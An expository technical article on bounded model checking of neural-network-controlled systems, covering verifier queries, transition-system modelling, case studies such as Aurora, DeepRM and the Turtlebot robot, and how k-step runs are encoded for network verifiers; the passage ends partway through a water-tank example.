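# Bounded model checking of neural network control systems with neural network verifiers

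## Neural network controllers, model checking and network verifiers

Bounded model checking of neural network control systems determines whether a system controlled by a neural network can enter a forbidden state within a fixed number of steps. It combines model checking with neural network verification. Model checking, which dates from the early 1980s, searches all behaviours of a system (originally a circuit or a communication protocol) for one that breaks a requirement. Neural network verification is much younger and checks whether a property holds for every output that a trained network can produce over a region of inputs. The combined method produces either a concrete sequence of states that ends in a forbidden one, or a proof that the model of the system allows no such sequence within that number of steps.

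Learned controllers have become common in autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power systems, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading network verifier. Engineers can test such a controller in simulation, but even extensive testing covers only the situations they simulate, and they can rarely tell from the network's weights what it will do in others.

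### A controller in its loop

A neural network control system is a closed loop between a controller and a plant, the control engineering term for whatever the controller acts on. The controller is a neural network that takes the current state as input and outputs an action. The plant then moves to its next state, which becomes the controller's next input.

Aurora, for example, is a neural network that decides how fast a computer should send data over the Internet. It learned to do so by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) examines a version that takes 30 numbers as input: the last ten values of the latency ratio, the sending ratio and the latency gradient. The latency ratio is the current delay divided by the smallest delay so far. The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by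 the number that arrived, so a value of 2 means that half of them were lost. The latency gradient shows whether the delay is rising or falling. The network has only 48 neurons and a single output. The sender speeds up if the output is positive, slows down if it is negative, and keeps its rate if it is zero.

The plant then changes state. Packets arrive or are lost, queues fill or drain, and other senders come and go, which produces one new value for each measurement. Each history drops its oldest value and adds the new one, and the network runs again on the resulting 30 numbers. The same action can lead to many different next states because the sender doesn't control the rest of the traffic.

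### What the network computes

A feedforward network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the standard equation for one layer:

$$y = f(Ax + b)$$

Here $x$ is the vector of inputs, $A$ a matrix of weights, $b$ a vector of constants called biases, and $f$ the activation function. In a ReLU network, $f$ is either the identity (usually in the last layer) or $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, applied to each entry separately. ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear. The input space divides into regions, and within each region the network is a linear function plus a constant.

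One of Bollig's examples is small enough to do by hand. It has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2), \quad y = h_1 + h_2 - h_3$$

For the input $(3, 5)$ the hidden values are 0, 5 and 0, so $y = 5$. For $(-1, -4)$ they are 3, 0 and 4, so $y = -1$. The network computes the larger of its two inputs, because $h_2 - h_3$ always equals $x_2$ and $h_1$ adds the amount, if any, by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$. Bollig also shows a network of the same shape with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and it is already hard to tell what function that one computes.

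### The verifier query

Given a network $N$, a condition $P$ on its input and a condition $Q$ on its output, a neural network verifier decides whether some input $x$ satisfies both $P(x)$ and $Q(N(x))$. The condition $Q$ is normally the negation of the engineer's requirement. SAT therefore comes with a concrete input that breaks the requirement, while UNSAT means that no such input exists and the requirement holds. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, follows the same convention. Its specifications define counterexamples, so showing that a specification is unsatisfiable proves the property (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

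Take the small network above, let both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and require that the output never exceed 1. Then $P$ is $0 \le x_1 \le 1 \wedge 0 \le x_2 \le 1$, and $Q$ is $y > 1$. Since $x_2$ is never negative here, $h_2 = x_2$ and $h_3 = 0$ throughout. Only $h_1$ can go either way, which leaves two cases:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $y = x_1$, which is at most 1.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y = x_2$, which is again at most 1.

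Neither case allows $y > 1$, so the answer is UNSAT, which covers infinitely many inputs. If we tighten the requirement to $y \le 0.9$, then $Q$ becomes $y > 0.9$ and the first case has a solution, such as $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$. The answer is now SAT, with that input as the counterexample.

Each case is a set of linear inequalities, which computers solve quickly, but every ReLU that can be either active or inactive doubles the number of cases, so $n$ of them can produce up to $2^n$ cases. When $P$ and $Q$ are conjunctions of linear inequalities, the problem is NP-complete. This means that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and that all known algorithms for it take exponential time in the worst case.

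Guy Katz and colleagues presented this result in 2017, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022). For the easy half, Katz and colleagues guessed a violating input and ran the network on it, but they did not show that such an input has a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which side of zero each ReLU's input falls on, as in the two cases above, and solve the linear problem that remains. They also show that the original problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output.

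Having few inputs makes small controllers easier to verify, but only to a point. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, under a standard assumption, simple enumeration is essentially the best possible method, and its running time has the number of inputs in the exponent. Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that, for worst-case networks, this hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights. A given network may still be easy to verify, but these results mean that a verifier's running time is difficult to predict and can increase greatly when the network is enlarged.

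### Transition systems, runs and properties

A transition system describes behaviour over time. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of initial states $I$, and a relation $T(x, x')$ that holds when $x'$ can directly follow $x$. A run is a sequence of states $x_1, x_2, \dots$ that starts in an initial state and in which $T$ holds between each state and the next.

*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) illustrates this with two computer processes that share a resource, such as a printer. A state is a pair of bits, one for each process, where 1 means the process is using the resource. The only initial state is 00. From 00 the system can move to 01 or 10, and from any other state it returns to 00. One possible run is 00, 01, 00, 10, 00.

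A safety property requires that the system never reach a bad state, which a predicate $B(x)$ marks. In the example, the bad state is 11, where both processes use the resource at once, and no run reaches it. A finite run that ends in a bad state refutes a safety property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, for instance that a particular process get its turn. Refuting it requires an infinite run. The simplest kind returns to an earlier state without having reached a good one, then repeats that loop forever. For example, the system can repeat the run 00, 10, 00 endlessly and never visit 01.

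For a congestion controller such as Aurora, slowing down under heavy packet loss is a safety property, while eventually speeding up when conditions stay excellent is a liveness property.

### Why one call is not enough

A verifier query like the one above covers one call of the network, which control engineers call an open-loop check. Suppose a verifier proves that no single decision of a congestion controller cuts the sending rate by more than 10%. Twenty 10% cuts in a row would still leave only about 12% of the original rate. Whether that can happen depends on the measurements that come back after each cut, which the query does not include. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, states that tools which check a network in isolation cannot establish that a closed loop stays safe over time.

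A SAT answer may not apply to the control loop either, because the loop may never produce the input for which the verifier found a bad output.

The one exception is a requirement that can be judged from a single input and output. If the verifier proves it for every possible input, it holds at every step of every run. Eliyahu and colleagues give an example of a requirement that cannot be judged this way. A video player that fetches one segment in low resolution over a fast connection has done little harm, but one that never raises the resolution has a serious fault, and a single decision is not enough to tell the two players apart.

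Tools were long built around the open-loop view. Ladner and colleagues list several weaknesses of VNN-LIB 1.0, the competition's standard specification format, including that it cannot express several applications of one network. Version 2.0, released in 2026 to fix these weaknesses, lets a specification declare several networks. Closed-loop verification also still lags in scale. Open-loop verifiers run on graphics processors and handle large networks, but Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, still call scalability the central obstacle for closed loops with nonlinear plants.

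### Classical bounded model checking

Early model checkers explored every reachable state, which becomes impossible as the number of states explodes. (A counter with $n$ bits already has $2^n$ of them.) In 1999 Armin Biere and colleagues proposed to look only at runs of limited length, and to hand the search to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula of true-or-false variables has a solution. For a horizon of $k$ states the formula is

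$$I(x_1) \wedge T(x_1, x_2) \wedge \dots \wedge T(x_{k-1}, x_k) \wedge \big(B(x_1) \vee \dots \vee B(x_k)\big)$$

The formula holds when the first state is initial, each state can follow the one before, and at least one of them is bad. Suppose that a programming error in the printer example adds a transition from 10 to 11. With $k = 1$ or $k = 2$ the formula has no solution. With $k = 3$ the solver returns 00, 10, 11, which shows the programmer how the failure happens. If the solver finds nothing, the user raises $k$ until a bug appears, the formula becomes too hard to solve, or $k$ reaches a bound beyond which longer runs could not reveal anything new. That bound is usually too large to reach, so in practice the method finds errors but seldom proves their absence. Biere and colleagues reported that it outperformed the older symbolic technique as long as $k$ stayed below roughly 60 to 80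 steps, and that most of the relevant companies had adopted it within three years. The method won the 2018 Computer Aided Verification Award, whose citation credits it with making model checkers "a standard tool for hardware verification" (reproduced in lecture slides by TU Graz, 2024).

### From the cart-pole to network verifiers

A neural controller does not fit this scheme as it stands. Its states are vectors of real numbers, and the relation $T$ has to include everything the network computes, so a solver for true-or-false variables is not enough.

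In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues tried a solver that also handles real arithmetic. Their plant was the cart-pole, a standard control exercise in which a cart moves left and right on a rail to balance a pole on top of it. A network with two hidden layers read the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and returned the force to apply. Each step covered 20 milliseconds. The network used exponential functions instead of ReLUs, and the physics used sines and cosines, so the group chose iSAT3, one of the few solvers that accept such functions. It narrows the interval in which each variable can lie.

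The first attempt went badly. The simulator computes each 20-millisecond step through ten smaller ones, and writing these out produced more than 400 constraints, with about as many auxiliary variables. iSAT3 discards very small improvements to an interval so that it does not go on forever, and here this left the intervals too coarse. It also kept recomputing the same quantities because it took the variables in an unlucky order. The group then added purpose-built routines that treat the network and the physics each as a single operation, so that the solver sees only five variables per step. The runs had a limit of 900 seconds and 8,000 megabytes of memory:

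| Property | Steps | Plain encoding | With special routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 2.07 s | 0.34 s |
| Simple | 3 | 660.12 s | 0.40 s |
| Simple | 4 | timeout | 0.43 s |
| Simple | 500 | out of memory | 75.32 s |
| Complex | 2 | 78.04 s | 0.48 s |
| Complex | 3 | timeout | 0.98 s |
| Complex | 10 | timeout | 1.74 s |

The 500 steps, or ten seconds of balancing, are for the simple property, which only requires the solver to push a range of starting states forward and find where it ends up. The complex property is about whether the system can reach a particular set of states, which is what a safety check needs to determine, and it forces the solver to reason backwards from outputs to inputs. The deepest instance for the complex property covers ten steps, or a fifth of a second. Scheibler and colleagues concluded that only small depths and very basic safety properties were within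 reach.

ReLU networks avoid part of this difficulty because they contain no exponentials, which makes the query decidable. *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach with a tool called Verily, which sends its queries to Marabou, a verifier built for networks with piecewise-linear activations. The paper gives the bounded model checking formulas for safety and liveness in full and applies them to three learned controllers.

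DeepRM assigns computing jobs to a cluster. One of its four properties held, which was that it always schedules a large job when that job is the only one waiting and all resources are free. The other three were each disproved within seconds. For example, DeepRM sometimes tried to start a job on a cluster that was already full. Some of its inputs can represent the same situation with many different values because of how its designers displayed the data, and some of these values triggered the bad decisions.

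Pensieve, which picks the resolution of streamed video, failed both of its tests. Marabou could not express the constraint that download time multiplied by throughput must equal the size of the segment, so the group fixed the download times in 160 different ways and ran a query for each, which took about 100 minutes per property. Because these queries covered only a sample of the possible histories, they could not have proved Pensieve correct, but they did find counterexamples. In 55 of them, Pensieve chose the lowest resolution although the conditions called for the highest.

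The third controller, Custard, sets sending rates much as Aurora does. The question was whether it could get stuck forever at a rate far below what the link can carry, and Marabou found no such state. (The result applies to a retrained copy, since the original used an activation function that Marabou did not support.)

All these checks used $k = 2$, the shortest horizon that contains a transition, and in effect covered only one decision. DeepRM's and Pensieve's properties each concern a single choice. For Custard, being stuck meant that the next state equals the current one, so one call of the network describes the whole loop. A controller that alternated forever between two rates, both too low, would have passed. In a later paper from the same group, Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that the properties "boil down to traditional one-shot DNN verification".

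A student abstract, *Bounded Model Checking of Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2020), judged several existing tools poorly suited to the task, including the general solver Z3 and the network verifier Reluplex. It proposed directly computing the set of outputs produced by a whole region of inputs. Eliyahu and colleagues continued to use Marabou in their 2021 tool whiRL, which copies the network once for each state in the run and joins the copies into a single query, so that Marabou checks several consecutive decisions together.

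## Describing the control loop as a transition system

whiRL can copy the network and join the copies only after its user has supplied the states $S$, the initial states $I$, the relation $T$ and the bad states $B$. The network comes ready-made from training. The rest is a description of the world that a person has to write, and the verifier takes it as given. If the description is wrong, the verifier still returns a correct answer, but about some other system.

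*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies Marabou as a step-wise tool, meaning one that analyses a single evaluation of a network. Everything in a bounded query that concerns time therefore comes from the user's $T$. According to the survey, checking whole runs requires knowing the plant's dynamics or approximating them conservatively.

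### What counts as a state

Eliyahu and colleagues take the network's input vector as the state. If input $i$ always lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, then $S$ is the box $[l_1, u_1] \times \dots \times [l_n, u_n]$, which contains infinitely many states. With this choice, the user does not have to model the plant's interior. For a congestion controller, the interior would include the queue in every router and the plans of every other sender, but the state contains only the measurements that reach the controller. Many requirements are also short to write, because $B$ can refer directly to the network's inputs and outputs.

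The drawback is that the inputs seldom determine the next state. Two situations with very different queues can produce the same measurements, and $T$ must then allow the successors of both. An input that counts down causes a different problem. Pensieve takes the number of video segments left as an input, so no state can recur, and a search for an endless loop finds nothing even if the controller is stuck.

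Facts that link one input vector to the next can also be hard to write down. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) had this difficulty in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* with the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. Its network takes as input seven distances from a lidar (a laser range sensor), plus the direction and distance of the target. An obstacle that the robot detects now can't vanish a moment later. But after the robot moves forward, no simple equation connects the seven new distances to the seven old ones, because the new distances depend on the shape of the obstacles, which is not in the state.

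Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use the plant's own variables instead. In one of their examples an object moves through a two-dimensional maze. The state is its position $(x, y)$, the network outputs $(a, b)$, and the next position is

$$x' = x + 0.1a, \qquad y' = y + 0.1b$$

Here the plant is two short equations, and the safety property is a rectangle that the object must not leave. This only works if someone knows the law of motion and can write it in a form the verifier accepts. Zhou and Tripakis judged that the network verifiers they considered could not handle even $x' = x + 0.1a$, because it combines a network's input with its output. The network must also take the plant's variables directly as input. If it takes a camera image instead, the model must also describe the camera, and if it takes past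 measurements, the state must store them.

For the cart-pole the two choices coincide, because that network reads exactly the four physical variables that describe the cart and the pole.

### The controller's part and the environment's part

In either case $T$ splits into two conditions, one for the network $N$ and one for the environment, which we can call $E$:

$$T(s, s') \;=\; \exists a.\;\; a = N(s) \,\wedge\, E(s, a, s')$$

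The action $a$ is not part of the state. It's a temporary variable, which one can eliminate by writing $N(s)$ in its place.

Zhou and Tripakis illustrate the split with a counter modulo 4. Without a network, the counter starts at 0, adds 1 at each step, and returns to 0 after 3. It is safe as long as $0 \le s \le 3$. In the version with a network, the environment only follows orders: if $a \ge 0$ it resets $s$ to 0, and if $a < 0$ it adds 1. Whether the counter ever leaves the safe range now depends on the network. A single ReLU is enough to control it correctly, for example $N(s) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 2) - 1$:

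| $s$ | $a = N(s)$ | Environment | $s'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | adds 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | adds 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | adds 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | resets | 0 |

The modeller copies the condition $a = N(s)$ directly from the trained weights, and retraining the network changes only this condition. $E$ requires judgement because it contains all the assumptions about the world. It also contains any hand-written rules that override the network, which Eliyahu and colleagues note some deployed systems have. A query that omits such a rule does not describe the deployed system.

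*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) divides the description further. Users of its tool, Reinfier, separately specify the state bounds, the initial condition, the transition condition and any extra conditions specific to one property. It helps to keep these extra conditions out of $T$. For example, one requirement on a congestion controller assumes that network conditions stay excellent throughout, which is not true of the Internet in general. If that assumption is included in $T$, a later reader may think an UNSAT answer covers all traffic.

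### Environments with several possible responses

$T$ is a relation and need not be a function, so one state can have many successors even though the network is deterministic. Reinfier's introductory example has a system whose inputs rise by at most 0.5 when the network's output is positive, and fall by at most 0.5 otherwise:

$$N(x) > 0 \Rightarrow x \le x' \le x + 0.5, \qquad N(x) \le 0 \Rightarrow x - 0.5 \le x' \le x$$

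Zhou and Tripakis add noise to their maze in the same way. The object moves by $0.1\,c\,a$ instead of $0.1a$, where $c$ can be anything between 0.5 and 1. If the object is at $x = 0.9$ and the network outputs $a = 1$, the object can land anywhere from 0.95 to 1.0. The safe region ends at 0.98, so any $c$ above 0.8 takes the object outside it and the answer is SAT. An UNSAT answer would have to hold for every possible sequence of $c$ values.

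The transition system has no probabilities, so a response that occurs once in a billion steps counts as much as the usual one. This suits a guarantee, but a SAT answer does not show how often the failure would happen. Amir and colleagues note the same limit for networks that choose their actions at random. They treated such networks as deterministic, so the check could reveal only whether a violation may occur. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, have since extended a related method from nondeterministic systems to probabilistic ones.

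### Starting from anywhere

The initial states depend on the property. The counter starts at 0, and a video player starts with an almost empty history. For congestion control, Eliyahu and colleagues set $I = \mathit{true}$, which makes every state initial. Routes change and other senders come and go, so the controller has to handle any situation.

If every state is a possible initial state, any bad state is itself a violating run of length one, so a safety check with $k = 1$ covers runs of every length. Unrolling to larger $k$ is still needed for failures that cannot be detected from a single state, such as staying at a low rate forever.

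Setting $I = \mathit{true}$ also allows initial states that the real system could never be in, such as a history of delays that no actual link would produce. An UNSAT answer is then stronger than the user needs, and a SAT answer may depend on one of these impossible states.

### Windows that slide

Many controllers read a short history, and successive histories overlap. Take a network that reads the last three sending ratios. At each step the values move one place to the left to make room for the new one:

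| Step | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

$T$ encodes this shift as two equations, $x'_1 = x_2$ and $x'_2 = x_3$. The new entry $x'_3$ can take any value within its bounds, unless the modeller knows something about how the plant reacts to the action.

The two equations rule out a one-step jump from $(1, 1, 1)$, a perfect connection, to $(2, 2, 2)$, a long record of heavy loss. The change takes at least three steps, so the network can respond along the way.

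The shift also makes the search smaller. A run of $k$ states with $t$ entries each contains $kt$ numbers, but only $t + k - 1$ of them are free. For Aurora's three histories of ten values, a run of eight states has 51 free numbers instead of 240. If a run repeats forever, the entries within each window must follow the same repeating pattern. For example, if a three-entry window alternates between two states, they must have the form $(p, q, p)$ and $(q, p, q)$.

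Amir and colleagues applied the same idea to space instead of time. The Turtlebot turns 30° at a time, and they set its seven lidar beams 30° apart. If the readings from left to right are $l_1, \dots, l_7$ and the robot turns right, the next readings are $l_2, \dots, l_8$, and only $l_8$ is new. An obstacle that was straight ahead is now one beam to the left, at the same distance. Twelve turns in the same direction bring the robot back to its original heading, so if the network chooses the same turn twelve times in a row, the robot will spin forever. A step forward doesn't shift the readings this way, so their multi-step queries cover only robots that turn on the spot.

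### Discrete actions

The Turtlebot's network has three outputs, $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$, which are scores for moving forward, turning left and turning right. The robot takes the action with the highest score, an operation known as argmax. A verifier needs no special support for it, since "the robot moves forward" is the same as $y_0 > y_1 \wedge y_0 > y_2$. For $m$ actions, $T$ becomes a choice between $m$ cases, each with its own rule $E_i$ for what happens next:

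$$T(s, s') \;=\; \bigvee_{i} \Big( E_i(s, s') \wedge \bigwedge_{j \ne i} y_i > y_j \Big), \qquad y = N(s)$$

The number of cases grows exponentially with the length of a run, so three actions over twelve steps allow $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ sequences. Amir and colleagues avoided this by fixing the sequence in advance, with one query for twelve left turns, another for twelve right turns, and another for a right turn followed by a left one. Each query is then a plain conjunction, but the queries don't cover loops that mix turns in other patterns.

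With strict inequalities, a state in which two actions tie for the top score has no successor, although the real robot would still do something. Using $\ge$ instead allows both actions, which is safe because the model then includes whichever one the robot takes.

Another way to encode the choice is to build it into the network. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an extra "action layer" for each action. The layer's output is negative where the network chooses that action and positive where it doesn't, so the verifier only has to bound one number. For the forward action, the output could be $\max(y_1, y_2) - y_0$, and ReLUs can compute the maximum, as in Bollig's small network.

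Some systems first discard the actions that are impossible in the current state, then choose the highest-scoring of the rest. Vinzent and Hoffmann's *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* describes this filtering as common practice and a challenge for its verification method. With such a filter, the comparison $y_i > y_j$ should apply only in states where action $j$ is available. Leaving the filter out of the model can cause false alarms. Eliyahu and colleagues found that DeepRM sometimes tries to start a job on a full cluster, but a scheduler with such a filter would discard that action.

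### When the answer carries over to the real system

An UNSAT answer is a statement about a formula. It becomes a statement about the real system under four premises:

1. Every state in which the real system can start satisfies $I$.
2. Whenever the real system can go from $s$ to $s'$ in one step, $T(s, s')$ holds.
3. $B$ holds in every state that is really bad.
4. The verifier returns UNSAT only if the formula has no solution.

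Suppose the real system could go through states $r_1, \dots, r_k$, one of which is bad. Then $I(r_1)$ holds by the first premise, $T$ holds between each state and the next by the second, and $B$ holds for the bad state by the third. So $r_1, \dots, r_k$ satisfy the formula, and by the fourth premise the verifier cannot have returned UNSAT.

This argument doesn't need the converse of the second premise, so $T$ may also allow steps that the real system can't take. $T$ is then an over-approximation. An UNSAT answer is still valid, but the verifier has more runs to rule out.

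A query with bound $k$ can miss a violation in a run that has fewer than $k$ states. For example, if a robot hits a wall in its third state and has no fourth state, no sequence of five states describes the crash, so a query with $k = 5$ misses it. Zhou and Tripakis exclude such cases by assuming that every state-action pair has at least one successor. The usual practice of starting with $k = 1$ and raising it step by step also avoids the problem, since the query with $k = 3$ finds the crash.

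A SAT result shows a real violation only if the first state of the returned run is a real starting state, the real system can take every step, and the state that $B$ marks is really bad. These conditions hold if $I$, $T$ and $B$ are exact. If $T$ is an over-approximation, the run may be real, or it may be a spurious counterexample, which exists only in the model, so somebody has to check it. Because the run consists of concrete numbers, one can go through it step by step and see whether the plant could respond that way.

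### A false alarm from a loose model

A spurious counterexample can arise in the counter if we simplify the network, which is usually the part of a query that takes the most computation. The network's only outputs on the safe states are $-1$ and $1$, so we can replace $a = N(s)$ with $a = -1 \vee a = 1$. Every real transition still satisfies the new $T$, but the action no longer depends on the state, so the counter may either reset or add 1 from any state.

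For $k \le 4$ the verifier still returns UNSAT. At $k = 5$ it returns the trace 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which leaves the safe range. The last step is false, because at 3 the real network outputs 1 and the counter resets. Zhou and Tripakis use this same step from 3 to 4 to show that the model has to record which outputs go with which states, not just the range of outputs. Here, adding the constraint that $a = 1$ when $s = 3$ removes the false counterexample.

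In this example, the environment does go from 3 to 4 when the action is $-1$, and the error was in the network's decision. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, identify such decisions as a new source of spurious runs, in addition to impossible transitions. Their tool starts with a coarse model and checks whether each violating run is genuine. If it isn't, the tool automatically adds detail to the model and searches again.

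A model can also be loose because it ignores some inputs. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added this option to the second version of whiRL. The user marks input fields that seem irrelevant to the property, and the tool merges all states that differ only in those fields. One merged state can follow another if any original state in the first can follow any original state in the second. If the answer is UNSAT, the property also holds for the full system. If the tool gets a spurious counterexample, it returns to the original query, and the simpler query has only added to the running time.

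### A worthless proof from a model with a gap

The opposite mistake is more dangerous because nothing draws attention to it. Suppose the network is correct again, but the physical counter occasionally registers one pulse as two. The real system can then go from 2 to 4, but $T$ still has only $s' = s + 1$. The verifier returns UNSAT for every $k$, even though the real counter can run through 0, 1, 2, 4. Its answer is correct for $T$, but the second premise is false. If the modeller lets the environment add either 1 or 2, the verifier returns SAT at $k = 3$, with the run 0, 2, 4.

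If a mistake in the formulas makes two constraints in $T$ contradict each other, no transition exists, and every query with $k \ge 2$ returns UNSAT whatever the property. A simple test is to replace $B$ with $\mathit{true}$, so that any run counts as a solution. If the answer is still UNSAT, the model contains an error.

Sometimes the gap is deliberate. Amir and colleagues counted an action as chosen only if its score beat the others by a margin. They wanted a fair comparison of networks trained with DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, whose scores have very different scales. They sampled about 4,000 decisions per algorithm and set each margin at the 75th percentile of the difference between the best and second-best scores. This gave 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO. In queries over several steps, they divided the margin by the number of steps. *Verification-Guided Shielding for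 Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also typically requires the wrong action to win by a margin.

The single-step margin was set so that in about three quarters of the sampled decisions, the winning action led by less than the margin. The robot moves forward even when that action leads by less than the margin, so UNSAT in these queries rules out only mistakes where the lead is larger. SAT answers are unaffected. Of the 2,340 collision queries, 2,126 returned SAT, so the other 214 results are weaker than they appear.

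In other respects the Turtlebot model is too loose, because it allows combinations of seven distances that perhaps no real room would produce. Many models used in practice are too loose in one place and too tight in another, so they support neither a SAT nor an UNSAT answer by themselves. A SAT answer can be tested by running the controller. Amir and colleagues took controllers that had failed their checks and ran them on a physical robot, where they did collide or turn in endless loops. An UNSAT answer provides no run to try, so the only way to check it is to re-examine the premises.

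## Turning k steps into one verification query

Once the user has described the loop and chosen a horizon $k$, whiRL generates the query automatically.

### The safety formula

If every state has at least one successor, a violating run of at most $k$ states exists exactly when this formula has a solution:

$$\exists x_1, \dots, x_k.\;\; I(x_1) \,\wedge\, \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i, x_{i+1}) \,\wedge\, \bigvee_{i=1}^{k} B(x_i)$$

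It has the same shape as the 1999 formula for circuits, but each $x_i$ is now a vector of real numbers, and $T$ contains a neural network. Splitting $T$ into the network $N$ and the environment $E$, and writing $y_i$ for the network's output in state $x_i$, gives

$$I(x_1) \,\wedge\, \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \big(y_i = N(x_i)\big) \,\wedge\, \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} E(x_i, y_i, x_{i+1}) \,\wedge\, \bigvee_{i=1}^{k} B(x_i, y_i)$$

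The query contains $k$ network evaluations but only $k-1$ environment steps. The last evaluation leads to no further state, but $B$ may depend on the controller's output there. In one of the properties that Eliyahu and colleagues wrote for Aurora, a state is bad if packet loss is heavy and the network's output is not negative, so checking the last state requires running the network on it. If $B$ depends only on the state, such as a position in a maze, the last copy of the network does not affect the answer.

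### Side-by-side copies

A network verifier expects one network, one input condition $P$ and one output condition $Q$. whiRL therefore puts $k$ copies of $N$ side by side and treats them as a single network $N'$, whose input is the whole run $(x_1, \dots, x_k)$ and whose output is $(y_1, \dots, y_k)$. A layer that computes $f(Ax + b)$ in the original becomes a layer with

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} A & & \\ & \ddots & \\ & & A \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b' = \begin{pmatrix} b \\ \vdots \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

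and zeros everywhere else in $A'$. No signal passes from one copy to another, so without further conditions the $k$ inputs would be independent of each other. The condition $P$ joins them into a run: it requires $I$ of the first block of inputs and $E$ of each pair of neighbouring blocks. $Q$ requires that at least one state be bad. If the verifier returns SAT, its solution is a list of input values, and cutting that list into $k$ blocks gives the violating run, state by state.

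For Aurora with $k = 8$, $N'$ has 240 inputs, 384 hidden neurons and 8 outputs. The worst-case number of on/off combinations of the hidden neurons rises from $2^{48}$ to $2^{384}$, which is why $k$ usually stays small.

In the standard form of a query, $P$ restricts only the inputs of the network, but $E(x_i, y_i, x_{i+1})$ links an output of one copy to an input of the next. Eliyahu and colleagues note that many verifiers, including Marabou, accept such mixed conditions. For a verifier that does not, the copies can sometimes be connected in sequence instead. If the next state is a piecewise-linear function of the current state and action, extra layers between the copies can compute it, leaving only $x_1$ and anything the environment is free to choose as inputs. These layers also need the current state, which must be carried unchanged alongside the network's own layers. Two ReLUs can carry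 each number, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$.

Until recently, users who wanted to pass such a query to several verifiers in the standard format had to merge the copies into one network file themselves. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file differs from the one that runs in the deployed system, and that solvers cannot share bounds between the copies. In the new format, the user declares one network and $k-1$ others as "equal-to" it, then writes $I$, $T$ and $B$ as assertions about all their inputs and outputs. If a solver has proved that a ReLU is active for every input in $S$, it can treat that ReLU as linear in all $k$ copies without repeating the proof. Roy and colleagues expect this sharing to make solvers drastically more efficient.

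Reinfier, the tool by Yang and colleagues, takes the same query in positive form. Its second condition is the requirement itself, which must hold in every run of depth $k$ that satisfies the first condition. Reinfier returns "Proven" or "Falsified" instead of UNSAT or SAT. Moving a property from one tool to the other requires negating the output condition, so "some state is bad" becomes "no state is bad".

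### A controller with one neuron

A very small system shows what the verifier receives. Let $x$ be the water level in a tank. The level rises by 0.3 per step, and a network with a single ReLU decides how much water to drain:

$$N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad x' = x + 0.3 - N(x), \qquad x_1 \in [0, 0.2]$$

The drain stays shut up to a level of 0.5 and opens progressively above that. Let a state be bad if $x \ge 0.8$, and take $k = 3$. With $z_i$ for the value that enters the ReLU in copy $i$, the query has nine variables:

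$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{Initial state:} && 0 \le x_1 \le 0.2 \\
&\text{Copy 1:} && z_1 = 2x_1 - 1, \quad y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) \\
&\text{Plant:} && x_2 = x_1 + 0.3 - y_1 \\
&\text{Copy 2:} && z_2 = 2x_2 - 1, \quad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) \\
&\text{Plant:} && x_3 = x_2 + 0.3 - y_2 \\
&\text{Copy 3:} && z_3 = 2x_3 - 1, \quad y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_3) \\
&\text{Bad state:} && x_1 \ge 0.8 \;\vee\; x_2 \ge 0.8 \;\vee\; x_3 \ge 0.8
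\end{aligned}$$

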